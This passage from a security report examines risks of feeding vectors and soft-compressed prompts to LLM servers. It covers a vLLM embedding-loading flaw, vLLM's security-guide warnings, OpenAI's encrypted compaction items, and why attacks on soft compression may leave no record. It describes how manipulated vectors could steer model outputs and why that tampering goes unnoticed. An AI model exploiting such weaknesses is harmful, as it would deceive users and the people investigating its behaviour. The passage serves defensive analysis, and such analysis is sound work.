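Accepting vectors from callers can endanger the server itself. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in how vLLM loaded embeddings from callers. A malformed file of vectors could corrupt the server's memory, crash the server and possibly let an attacker run code on it. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 until the developers fixed it in 0.11.1. NIST published the entry on 20 November 2025, and an assessment made four days later in MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) lists exploitation as "none".

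vLLM's *Security* guide now describes a limit of 2 GiB on the memory that a caller's vectors may occupy, because a file of a few hundred bytes can declare a size of hundreds of gigabytes. The guide also warns that an API key, the password that callers send with a request, protects only some of the server's addresses. At least one unprotected address gives access to the same inference functions as the protected ones. An operator who enables embeddings for trusted users and relies on the key alone could therefore be accepting vectors from anyone who can reach the server.

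The guide also warns that when vLLM runs a model across several machines, they exchange data, including the key-value cache, without encryption by default. vLLM also loads files from its cache directories without checking whether someone has changed them, so the guide tells operators to keep these directories private.

The guide warns that a cache can give a user the wrong vectors even without a break-in. Callers may label an image or audio file, or its precomputed embeddings, with an identifier so that the server can reuse earlier work. If two callers choose the same identifier for different files, the server silently discards the second file and uses the results from the first, so the guide recommends random identifiers. It does not list prompt embeddings among the inputs that can be labeled this way, but a store of compressed documents could have the same problem if it looked them up by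 predictable names.

Like vLLM's page on prompt embeddings, these notices do not cover well-formed vectors with hostile content.

### Compacted conversations

OpenAI's programming interface can shorten a long conversation through compaction. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the result as an encrypted item that the user cannot read. OpenAI's guide also says that the item is encrypted, and it calls what the model produces a "summary". Open Responses (2026), a specification for interfaces of this type, also calls the contents an encrypted summary. In the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a user quotes OpenAI documentation as saying that the item preserves the model's "latent understanding", which could suggest that it contains vectors. None of these documents shows that the item is a soft prompt.

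xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar encrypted item and tells callers to send it back unmodified. If these items contain text, the closest evidence comes from attacks on compressors that write text, such as COMA and CAPE, rather than from SoftCom.

### Recorded incidents

The *CompressionAttack* paper, the two LinkedIn papers, vLLM's security guide and the records of vLLM's embedding flaw do not report any real attack on soft compression. This is only weak evidence of safety, because such an attack could easily go unnoticed.

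Soft compressors make many errors without any attack, so a user would have little reason to suspect that tampering caused a particular wrong answer. At LinkedIn, a manipulated posting would appear a few places higher than it should.

An investigator who suspected an attack would need to know what the model had read. Logged vectors would help little because a person cannot read them, and the original text may not be in the logs. With Dynamo, the original text need not reach the server. vLLM puts placeholder tokens where the vectors go, so a log of tokens would not contain the vectors' content.

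Storing the vectors takes far more space than storing text. ICAE's 128 memory slots on Mistral-7B contain 4,096 numbers each, which comes to about 1 MB in total at 16 bits per number, while the 512 tokens they replace are roughly 2 KB of English text. A checksum would take almost no space, but an investigator could not use it to recover what the model had read.

Low detection rates also make an empty record likely even if attacks occur. If each attack independently has a probability d of being recognised and reported, the probability that n attacks leave no public record is (1 − d)ⁿ. With d at 5%, there is about a 60% chance that ten attacks would all go unrecorded. Neither d nor the number of systems that use soft compression is known. The lack of known incidents may therefore mean that attacks are rare, that few systems are worth attacking, or that nobody has recognised the attacks.
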